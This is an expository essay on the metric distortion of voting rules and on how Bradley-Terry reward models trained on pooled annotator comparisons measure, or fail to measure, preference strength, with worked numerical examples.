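The ratio can be arbitrarily close to three. If O is at 0 and W is at 2 on a line, with 49 voters at 0 and 51 at 1 or slightly closer to W, the total cost is about 51 for O and 51 + 98 = 149 for W. That ratio is 2.9, and it approaches three as the vote gets closer to even. The 51 voters barely prefer W and the other 49 strongly prefer O, as in Dahl's intensity problem. W comes this close to the worst case despite having a majority of first choices, so IRV and plurality rule would also elect it.

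In the election where 49 voters put Left first, 2 put Centre first and 49 put Right first, Centre may have the smallest total distance from the voters. If Left, Centre and Right are at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and each voter is at the same point as her favourite, the total is 98 for Centre and 100 for each of the others.

Centre can do worse in two dimensions. Suppose Left and Right stay 2 apart, but Centre moves off the line until it is 1.9 from both. The ballots stay the same, but Centre's total distance from the voters is about 186 and Left's is about 102, a ratio of 1.8.

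The limit of three applies to the ratio of total costs, and it assumes that a distance of zero is the natural zero point for cost. It doesn't guarantee a third of the best possible total utility. If a voter's utility is 2 minus her distance, the same positions give Centre a total of about 14 and Left about 98, which is seven times as much.

### How close rules come to the best possible

The example on a line, with two candidates and a tied vote, shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved that the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests, has a distortion of 5. They conjectured that some rule would achieve 3 and suggested Ranked Pairs, but Goel and colleagues showed in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) that its distortion is at least 5. Munagala and Wang lowered the guarantee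 to 4.236 in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019), and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah lowered it to 3 in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020).

Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same guarantee. Each candidate starts with a point for every first choice. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has any, and the last candidate with points wins. Centre wins in the 100-voter example, despite its few first choices, because nobody ranks it last. The 45 Left voters can remove all of Right's points and the 45 Right voters all of Left's, leaving Centre with its ten.

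Head-to-head results contain less information than full rankings. The Copeland rule's distortion of 5 is the best possible for a rule that uses only who beats whom, according to *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025). For rules that also use the share of votes in each contest, the best possible distortion is between 3.1128 and 3.9312, according to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

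Skowron and Elkind proved in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* that IRV's distortion grows with the number of candidates, k, at a rate between √log k and log k. They also proved that every rule that gives fixed points for each rank, including the Borda count, has distortion that grows at least as fast as √log k. These are slow rates, but they mean that neither IRV nor the Borda count has a fixed limit on distortion, as the Condorcet winner does with its limit of three.

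Randomness helps here too. Picking a random voter and electing her first choice has a distortion of just under 3. The best bound then stood at about 2.75 for more than three years, until two papers lowered it to 2.5 in 2026. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, lowered it to 2.1248, very close to the 2.11264 that no rule can beat. (They credit the main ideas of their analysis to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.)

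The table compares distortion under the two sets of assumptions. "Order" means that the figure leaves out constant factors.

| Rule | Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | Costs are distances |
|---|---|---|
| Electing a Condorcet winner, if there is one | No limit | 3 |
| Borda count | No limit | At least order √log k |
| IRV | Grows exponentially with k | Between order √log k and order log k |
| Best rule without randomness | Order k² | 3 |
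| Best rule with randomness | Order √k | Between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

Some results assume, as IRV's defenders often do, that voters like their first choice much more than their second. Kahng and colleagues study plurality rule when each voter's second choice is worth at most α times as much to her as her first. By their formula, with three candidates and utilities that add up to 1 for each voter, plurality's distortion is at most 6 if α is 1 and at most about 1.4 if α is 0.1. When α is that small, first choices are enough to find a nearly optimal candidate.

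Condorcet rules gain less from the corresponding assumption about distances. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah show that even if every voter's favourite matches her position exactly, no deterministic Condorcet rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 with ten candidates, and this lower bound approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows. Their own rule does better in such cases, partly because it doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner. So if voters care far more about their first choices, there is a case for giving those choices more weight. However, ranked ballots don't reveal α, which describes the voters' utilities.

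## How a reward model gets sizes from comparisons

A voter fills in a ranked ballot once, but someone who chooses between the same two options many times may not always pick the same one. The share of contrary answers might show how strongly she prefers one option. Reward models rely on this idea. If an annotator picks response A over response B 99 times in 100, training pushes the two responses' scores much further apart than if she picks A 60 times in 100.

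### From choice frequencies to score gaps

In the Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert sets it out, each option i has a positive strength pᵢ. The chance that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ),

so an option with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. A reward model's score r is the natural logarithm of the strength. Substituting p = eʳ gives

P(i over j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

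The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Rearranging the formula turns a frequency into a score gap:

rᵢ − rⱼ = ln[P / (1 − P)].

If an annotator picks A 75 per cent of the time, the inferred reward gap is about 1.1. At 95 per cent the gap is 2.9, and at 99 per cent it is 4.6.

Training finds these gaps by minimising a loss. For each comparison, the loss is −ln σ(r of the chosen response − r of the rejected one). It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.29 if the chosen response is ahead by 1.1, and 1.39 if it is behind by 1.1. Suppose an annotator picks A in 75 of 100 repeats. With a gap of d, the average loss is

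−0.75 ln σ(d) − 0.25 ln σ(−d).

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, which again gives a gap of 1.1. A larger gap would lower the loss on the 75 choices of A, but it would raise the loss on the 25 choices of B by more.

Psychologists had the idea long before machine learning. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an option varies from one occasion to the next, and that she picks whichever option makes the better impression at the time. The further apart two options' average impressions are, the more consistently she picks the one with the higher average. Thurstone assumed that impressions follow a normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, and in 1959 R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on the rule that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. Sun, Shen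 and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that Thurstone's account also produces the Bradley-Terry formula if impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one.

A score gap measures how much better one response is only under these conditions:

- The annotator's errors depend on how much the responses differ in value, and not on how easy the difference is to see.
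- The noise in her judgements has a known level.
- The curve that turns gaps into probabilities has the right shape.
- The data contain enough choices to estimate those probabilities.

### Obvious differences and important ones

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which annotators' error rates don't reflect how much better one response is than the other. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators reject the worse response almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

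Two preferences that an annotator expresses "almost every time" can still differ in frequency. A frequency of 99 per cent implies a gap of 4.6, and 99.99 per cent implies 9.2. But telling these frequencies apart would take hundreds of repeats, and the difference might reflect lapses of attention rather than how much the annotator cares. If her true frequency is 99 per cent, she has a 37 per cent chance of making no slips in 100 repeats, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

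A reward model can also infer too small a gap. Two long medical answers might differ only in the dose they recommend. Annotators who don't notice would choose each about half the time, which implies a gap near zero, although they would care a great deal if someone pointed out the error.

Economists have models of choice in which noise depends on how hard two options are to compare as well as on their values. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that people choose more randomly when they have to trade off several very different attributes. Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition that someone's choices must meet if values alone explain them. It requires that if she picks X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, she picks X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The Bradley-Terry model implies this condition.

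A spelling mistake could easily break strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose an annotator finds responses A and B equally good but very different, and picks each half the time. A* is a copy of A with one spelling mistake. She picks A over A* 99 per cent of the time, because the mistake is the only difference. The mistake hardly matters when she compares A* with B, so she picks B over A* only 55 per cent of the time. The condition would require at least 99 per cent.

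No set of scores fits all three frequencies, but training still produces scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The score penalty for the spelling mistake therefore depends on which pairs the developers collected.

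| Pairs in the data | Score gap between A and A* |
|---|---|
| A with A*, and A with B | 4.6 |
| A with B, and B with A* | 0.2 |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.6 |

In the last case, the reward model gets every frequency wrong. It predicts that the annotator will pick A over A* 83 per cent of the time, A over B 66 per cent and B over A* 71 per cent.

Researchers who design systems to choose which pairs to show people also disagree about how noise behaves. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes a common assumption that favours comparing items that are far apart, and another under which distance makes no difference. It warns that items too far apart may have no common ground for comparison, which would make the answers less reliable.

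### Careful annotators and intense ones

Even if errors depend only on value, a consistent annotator may be careful rather than have strong preferences. Sun and colleagues multiply the gap in value by a number β, the annotator's ability, so she picks the better response with probability σ(β × gap). At β = 0 she guesses, and as β grows she approaches perfect accuracy. If one annotator has β = 2 and a true gap of 1, and another has β = 1 and a true gap of 2, both pick the better response 88 per cent of the time, so we can infer only the product of ability and gap from their choices.

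Lotteries had a similar limit in the earlier example, where Ben and Cara made the same choices although Cara had ten times as much at stake. If a single annotator's β never changes, the ratios between gaps are still correct. But β could easily vary with the subject. A doctor who works as an annotator may judge medical answers more reliably than poems. A reward model trained on her choices would then exaggerate the strength of her preferences about medicine relative to those about poetry.

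Sun and colleagues also calculate how accurate labels would be if the values of a language model's responses to a prompt were normally distributed with standard deviation s. Annotators would pick the better of two random responses about 67 per cent of the time if β²s² were 1, and 84 per cent if it were 10. More skilled annotators and more varied responses raise accuracy in the same way, so you can't tell from accuracy alone which a dataset has.

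### The shape of the curve

Thurstone's normal distribution gives different gaps from the Bradley-Terry model. The two models use different units, so the table also shows each gap as a multiple of the gap for 75 per cent.

| How often the annotator picks A | Bradley-Terry gap | Multiple | Thurstone gap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.7 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
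| 99% | 4.60 | 4.2 | 2.33 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 6.3 | 3.09 | 4.6 |

Suppose a developer can make one improvement that annotators prefer 99.9 per cent of the time, but must give up five improvements, each of which they prefer 75 per cent of the time. The single improvement is worth 6.3 of the smaller ones under the Bradley-Terry model but only 4.6 under Thurstone's, so the exchange is worthwhile only under Bradley-Terry.

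*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) measured this kind of error in simulations with 100 items. When the noise was normal, the Bradley-Terry estimate of one item's score had a bias of more than 0.16, while a method that did not assume a particular curve had almost no bias. Part of the error may come from a difference in units, since the simulated normal noise was narrower than the logistic noise that Bradley-Terry assumes.

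We can sometimes learn the curve from the choices themselves. Suppose someone picks A over B 75 per cent of the time and B over C 75 per cent of the time. If errors depend only on gaps, the two gaps are equal, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. How often she picks A over C then gives the height of the curve at double the gap. Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that, because gaps add in this way, varied enough comparisons let us separate the unknown curve from the gaps, except for one common scale.

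This needs a lot of data. In the example with A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will pick A over C 90 per cent of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 91 per cent, so telling them apart would take thousands of repeated choices. The method also assumes that errors track value, which the spelling example gives reason to doubt.

It also isn't obvious whether strength or its logarithm is the right measure of value under Luce's rule. Take three responses with strengths 1, 3 and 9. Their reward model scores are the logarithms, 0, 1.1 and 2.2, so the two steps are equal. If value were proportional to strength, the step from 3 to 9 would be three times as large as the step from 1 to 3. Both measures predict the same choices, so someone who adds up scores is assuming that equal odds mean equal gains in value.

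### One label per pair

In practice, annotators rarely repeat a comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with a public chatbot ranking that applied the Bradley-Terry model to 130 language models. The ranking used more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each language model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many labels as responses.

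With a single label, the formula gives no finite gap between A's score and B's. If the annotator picks A, the loss keeps falling however far A's score rises above B's. A reward model gets finite gaps by generalising. It is a neural network that gives similar scores to similar responses, so labels on other pairs limit the gap between A and B.

Suppose annotators compare a polite response with an otherwise similar blunt one on each of 100 prompts, and they pick the polite response on 75. A network that cannot distinguish the prompts will learn a gap of about 1.1 in favour of politeness. This estimate is reasonable if annotators moderately prefer politeness on every prompt. But the network would learn the same gap if they strongly preferred politeness on 75 prompts and bluntness on the other 25.

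*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses extra signals of preference strength in its own method, but it also makes the best case that ordinary training captures some of that strength. The Bradley-Terry model links the probability that one response is preferred to another to the gap between their scores. The loss rewards accurate probabilities, so training pushes the network towards the gaps that would produce them. Giving each response a single score also forces the gaps to be consistent with one another, and the network's smoothness keeps them finite. Kaufmann and colleagues add that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably not work so well if the sizes of the gaps were arbitrary. This last point is weaker, because a language model can improve a great deal from a reward model that only gets the order right.

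They also simulated choices between items whose true values they knew, trained a small neural network on the choices, and measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps in value. A correlation of zero would mean the network had learned nothing about size. The correlation was clearly above zero for choices with Bradley-Terry noise and for choices from a model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold.

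The correlation was also above zero when the simulated choices contained no noise, so inconsistency cannot explain it. The information presumably came from the items' attributes. If one response is more accurate and another is clearer, choices between many such pairs show how much clarity makes up for a given loss of accuracy. A network can learn sizes from these trade-offs if the attributes affect value in a regular way. Unlike the source of information that Thurstone and Luce described, this one doesn't require annotators to make mistakes.

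Kaufmann and colleagues accept that the information may be weak and noisy, and depends on the data and the model's assumptions. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about prompts. When both responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the predictions. It advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, the calibration of its probabilities and its effects in use, rather than treating its scores as absolute utilities.

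### Whitfill and Slocum's theorem

Whether sizes are necessary depends on the decision. Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer choosing between language models, each of which gives every prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developer's preferences between language models meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so a language model's value is the sum of the expected values of its responses to all the prompts. The data consist of any number of labels, each recording which of two responses to a prompt the developer prefers.

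Their Theorem 4.1 states that no algorithm using only these labels can select the developer's favourite language model for every set of available language models and every possible preference. The proof needs only two language models and two prompts.

1. Let M and N be the only language models available. They respond identically to every prompt except two. M's response to prompt 1 is better than N's, and N's response to prompt 2 is better than M's.
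2. Imagine two developers, Dana and Eve, who agree on which response to each prompt is better. For Dana, the difference on prompt 1 is worth 10 and the difference on prompt 2 is worth 1, so she prefers M. For Eve, the values are 1 and 10, so she prefers N.
3. Dana and Eve give the same label to every comparison, so their datasets are identical, however large they are.
4. The algorithm therefore selects the same language model for both. If it selects M, it fails Eve, and if it selects N, it fails Dana.

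The same reasoning applied to the 100 voters whose ballots were the same whether they valued Centre at 0.1 or 0.9. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one language model gives slightly better responses to two prompts, gaining 0.2 on each, while another avoids a critical medical error on a third prompt, gaining 100. Counting wins favours the first model, even though the second has the much larger total gain.

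The theorem is about a single developer's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum explicitly set aside the question of how to combine different people's preferences. The theorem also assumes that the same comparison always gets the same label, so it doesn't cover noise that carries information about preference strength. If Dana's and Eve's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model with these values, Dana would almost never choose the worse response to prompt 1, but would choose the worse response to prompt 2 about 27 per cent of the time. Eve would do the reverse. With enough repeated comparisons, an algorithm could tell them apart.

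The Bradley-Terry model therefore escapes the theorem by using the annotator's noise as the common unit for all prompts. An improvement on one prompt counts as twice as large as an improvement on another if it is twice as large relative to that noise. The escape works only as well as the assumption that the noise means the same thing on medical questions as on poems. (The arbitrary constant for each prompt does no harm here. Every language model has to respond to every prompt, so the constant adds the same amount to all their totals.)

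The theorem also concerns the worst case. If one available language model gives the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses is enough to identify it. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs. They followed 100 held-out comparisons while training a language model by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons had a higher loss at the end than at the start.

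### Does the Bradley-Terry model imply logistic values?

Whitfill and Slocum have another argument against using the Bradley-Terry model to measure strength. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. They claim that if the Bradley-Terry model were right, these amounts would follow a logistic distribution. The actual distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails.

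The Bradley-Terry model does not specify how the true gap between two responses varies from one pair to another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model by assuming that, for a given pair, the difference between two noisy impressions follows a logistic distribution centred on the true gap. This assumption describes only repeated judgements of one pair. If every pair in a dataset had a true gap of exactly 1, annotators would pick the better response 73 per cent of the time, and the model could still fit perfectly.

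Whitfill and Slocum's distribution combines thousands of pairs with different true gaps, so its shape cannot refute the model. A better test would be to have people repeat the same choices and check whether the odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they should be 6 to 1 for A over C. The spelling and medical example doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Neither does Whitfill and Slocum's finding that training on the amounts people would pay predicted such amounts with 56 per cent less error than training on choices.

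### When order is enough

Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires knowing only their order. If a developer generates three responses and keeps the one with the highest score, scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 300. Sun and colleagues use the term order consistency for the requirement that a truly better response always gets a higher score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true values meets this requirement.

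They conclude that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model for this purpose. Instead, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and use the classifier's output as the score. They compared the two in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, and report that the classifier works well. Its scores still have sizes, but developers don't have to treat them as measures of strength.

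Order is not enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting point, even on one prompt. With the usual form of penalty, as Kallus explains, the best language model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(r/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and λ is 1. If their scores differ by 1, training should make the better response appear 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95 per cent. Multiplying every score by the same number has the same effect as changing λ. A developer who fixes the total amount of drift in advance therefore needs to know the gaps only up to a common scale, but stretching some gaps more than others changes the result.

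Choosing between improvements on different prompts also requires sizes, because even a single ranking of all the responses to all the prompts may not settle the choice. Suppose the responses to one prompt are worth 0 and 2, and the responses to another are worth 1 and 4. A developer who can have the better response to only one prompt should choose the second, for a total of 4 instead of 3. If the responses to the first prompt were worth 0 and 6, and those to the second 5 and 7, the ranking would be the same, but choosing the first prompt would now give a total of 11 and choosing the second only 7. Developers face a similar choice when a change helps some users and harms others.

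The sizes of preferences also matter when a choice involves risk. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose a good result is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a catastrophe 0, and the risky action has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its expected value is 0.95, so the system should take the risk. If a catastrophe is worth −10 instead, the order of the three results is the same, but the risky action's expected value falls to 0.45 and the safe action is better.

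## What a reward pooled from many annotators measures

Developers usually train one reward model on the choices of many annotators, without identifying who made each choice. The Bradley-Terry model treats contrary choices as noise around a single set of values, but some annotators make contrary choices because they want something different. A gap between two responses' scores may therefore reflect how many annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, how strongly they prefer it, or both.

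### The 100 voters as annotators

Suppose the 100 voters in the earlier example are annotators, and Left, Centre and Right are three responses to one prompt. Each annotator still values her favourite at 1, and the 90 who rank Centre second value it at m. The developers repeatedly choose an annotator and a pair of responses at random and record which response she picks.

Suppose first that annotators always follow their rankings. Centre then beats Left in 55 per cent of comparisons and Right in 55 per cent, and Left beats Right in 51 per cent. In the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, Centre scores about 0.19 higher than Left. This gap is the same whether m is 0.1 or 0.9, because it depends only on how many annotators prefer each option in a pair.

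Now suppose each annotator sometimes picks the response she likes less, and that she chooses one response over another with probability σ(4 × the difference between her utilities). The number 4 is the slope, which sets how quickly her errors disappear as the difference grows. If m is 0.9, Left's supporters only slightly prefer Left to Centre, and they pick Centre 40 per cent of the time. Right's supporters almost always pick Centre over Left, as do Centre's own. Centre's overall win rate against Left is

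0.45 × 0.401 + 0.45 × 0.973 + 0.10 × 0.982 ≈ 0.72.

If m is 0.1, the same calculation gives

0.45 × 0.027 + 0.45 × 0.599 + 0.10 × 0.982 ≈ 0.38.

A reward model would score Centre 0.93 above Left in the first case and 0.49 below it in the second. In both cases, the response with the highest total utility gets the highest score, although the rankings are identical.

This works because all the annotators have the same slope. Suppose m is 0.9, but Left's supporters are consistent, with a slope of 40, and Right's supporters are erratic, with a slope of 1. Centre then beats Left only 43 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores Left slightly higher than Centre, even though Centre's total utility is twice Left's.

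Even when annotators share a slope, the option with the higher total can get the lower score. The logistic curve flattens out, so once an annotator picks her favourite almost every time, a stronger preference hardly changes her choices. Centre has a higher total than Left if m is above 0.39, but the value of m at which Centre gets the higher score depends on the slope.

| Slope shared by all annotators | Centre scores higher than Left if m is above |
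|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| No errors | 0 |

Less consistent annotators therefore reveal more about the intensity of their preferences, but developers need many more comparisons to measure the resulting small differences in win rate.

### Which case do real annotators resemble?

The annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and at least two explanations fit that figure. Perhaps they all prefer the same response in each pair but pick it only 84 per cent of the time, so that two annotators agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Or perhaps they never make errors, and 84 per cent prefer one response while the rest prefer the other. Either way, a reward model would learn a gap of about 1.7 between the two responses' rewards. Asking the same person the same question twice would distinguish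 the explanations, because she would contradict herself 27 per cent of the time in the first case and never in the second.

There is evidence that some disagreement is more than random error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They trained reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the labels recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. Their models estimated a range of values for each response instead of a single score. Differences between responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels alone, but 53 per cent for both together. They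 attributed the rest to hidden context.

Mixing the two criteria also made ordinary reward models more likely to prefer harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, a model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues count an annotator's random errors as hidden context too, so their measure of it does not separate carelessness from differences in values.

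The closest evidence on preference strength is Whitfill and Slocum's finding that a model trained on choices predicted the amounts people would pay much less accurately than one trained on such amounts. The gap should have been small if choice frequencies captured intensity well. But part of it could come from a difference in units, since scores learned from choices are in units of annotators' noise and the payments were in money. The finding also doesn't establish whether annotators share a slope.

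### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on choices pooled from many annotators ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. If annotators always choose the response they rank higher, this is the Borda count order. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

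*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof and traces the proof's central equation to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929. P(y over z) is the share of comparisons that y wins against z.

1. At the lowest possible loss, a small change to y's score r(y) can't reduce the loss any further. This means that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses z equals the average of P(y over z). In other words, the model predicts each response's average win rate correctly.
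2. The predicted average rises whenever r(y) rises.
3. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

The model can still be wrong about individual pairs. In the example without errors, it predicts that Centre will win 54.7 per cent of comparisons with Left and 55.3 per cent with Right, when the true figure is 55 per cent for both.

The mistakes can be much larger. In the earlier example with groups of 60 and 40 voters, C is a slightly worse copy of B, and B wins the Borda count. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, and total utility ranks the candidates in the same order. But if these voters were annotators who never made errors, the reward model would score B about 0.3 above A and predict that B wins 58 per cent of its comparisons with A, although B wins only 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that there are cases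 in which every majority agrees with average utility but the reward model does not.

They also identify a condition under which the scores do put responses in order of average utility. Annotators' deviations from each response's average utility must be independent across responses and have the same distribution, with no unusual gap around zero. The 100 annotators don't meet this condition. The distributions differ, because utilities for Left are mostly 0 or 1 while 90 annotators give Centre exactly m. The deviations also aren't independent, because anyone who likes Left is likely to dislike Right.

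Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses. They also mention the standard criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that people love or hate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this criticism with summaries of different lengths.

| Annotators | Short | Medium | Long |
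|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| One third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If annotators choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with a slope of 1, the medium summary gets the highest score despite having the lowest average utility. It wins only 50.3 per cent of comparisons against each of the others, but would win 67 per cent if the annotators never made errors.

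Scores also depend on which responses the developers include in the comparisons. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups of annotators compare three responses. Raising the third response's share of the responses sampled for comparison from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They applied the same calculation to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing the sampling could change the Borda order for 306 and the top answer for 136. They had to infer each group's utilities from its members' answers, so the surveys show how sensitive the Borda order is to sampling but don't measure intensity separately.

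Language models make this sensitivity worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of the others. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers must decide what counts as close.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the 100-annotator example, that would turn Centre's 55 per cent into a win, the same label as a unanimous vote. The reward model then orders responses by how many majority contests they win, as the Copeland rule does, and loses any information about intensity in the win rates.

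### Can anonymous comparisons reveal the average?

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no training method can recover average utility from the pooled data in every case if annotators always pick the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to noisy annotators whose choice probabilities change continuously with their utilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Recovering average utility can be impossible even with only two responses and two types of annotator.

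Consider two populations that choose between responses A and B, with a slope of 1:

- In the first, a quarter of annotators prefer A by 5 and three quarters prefer B by 0.68. The first group picks A 99 per cent of the time and the second 34 per cent, so A wins half of all comparisons. On average, annotators value A about 0.74 more than B.
- In the second, the names are swapped. A still wins half of all comparisons, but B has the higher average.

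No method can pick the better response in both populations, because both produce the same anonymous data. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if choice probabilities were linear in utility differences, since A's overall win rate would then depend only on the average difference.

Knowing which choices came from the same person helps to tell the two populations apart. Suppose each annotator judges A against B three times, with independent errors. All three choices favour A for 27 per cent of annotators in the first population and 22 per cent in the second. Two judgements each would not be enough, because 33 per cent of annotators in each population would pick A twice. But two judgements would distinguish either population from one in which everybody was indifferent, where 25 per cent would pick A twice.

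Shirali and colleagues use paired judgements like these to estimate how much annotators' preferences vary, and use the estimate to correct direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. This correction is approximate. For an exact answer, they need a label on every pair from each type of annotator, and they train only on pairs where all types agree. If one type prefers A by 3 and another prefers B by 1, the odds that they both pick A rather than both pick B are e³ × e⁻¹ = e², so the odds depend on the sum of their preferences. However, the two types agree only 29 per cent of the time, and the other labels are not used. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that finds the right answer must discard every disagreement.

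They tested the idea on chatbot conversations with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model matched the average utility on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels matched it on 93.9 per cent. Pooling did fairly well in this test, but the researchers chose the annotators' utilities and gave every annotator Bradley-Terry noise. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical. This avoids wasting labels, but it still assumes that one unit of score means the same for every type.

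### When everyone prefers the response with the lower score

If a reward model can give any response any score, it never ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less, a property called Pareto optimality. Real reward models have to generalise to new responses, so they cannot set every score separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that they can therefore violate Pareto optimality.

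Ge and colleagues represent each response by a list of numbers, its features, and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them, with weights chosen in training. They also assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum and that the developers know how every annotator ranks every pair. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate Pareto optimality.

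Their counterexample needs only two features. Suppose two thirds of annotators want the sum of the features to be high, while the other third want the first feature to be low and don't care about the second. Response a has features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0), so the first group ranks them a, b, c and the second group ranks them c, b, a. The best-fitting scores are 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Training can produce these scores exactly by giving the first feature a weight of 0.47 and the second a weight of 0.

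Now we add a near-copy of c with features (−0.01, 0.02), along with near-copies of a and b to keep the weights almost the same. Both groups prefer the copy of c to c itself, the first because its features have a higher sum and the second because its first feature is lower. But the reward model scores the copy slightly lower than c, because the model hardly uses the second feature.

Ge and colleagues also test a condition called pairwise majority consistency. If the majority preferences form a complete ranking that the reward model can produce, the model should produce it. Training with these losses can also fail this condition. A rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can satisfy it, but they prove that every such rule with weighted-sum scores violates Pareto optimality. They propose a rule that meets both conditions by combining majority contests with a requirement to respect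 unanimous preferences.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models. It can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. For polynomials, the counterexample uses more responses as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that datasets causing this failure exist, but they don't show that such datasets are common.

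They also found that, under suitable assumptions, ordinary training satisfies Pareto optimality when scores are weighted sums of features, the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally, and the two responses differ by the same amount in every pair. Majority consistency can still fail. Developers could try to get closer to these conditions by choosing or reweighting their comparisons.

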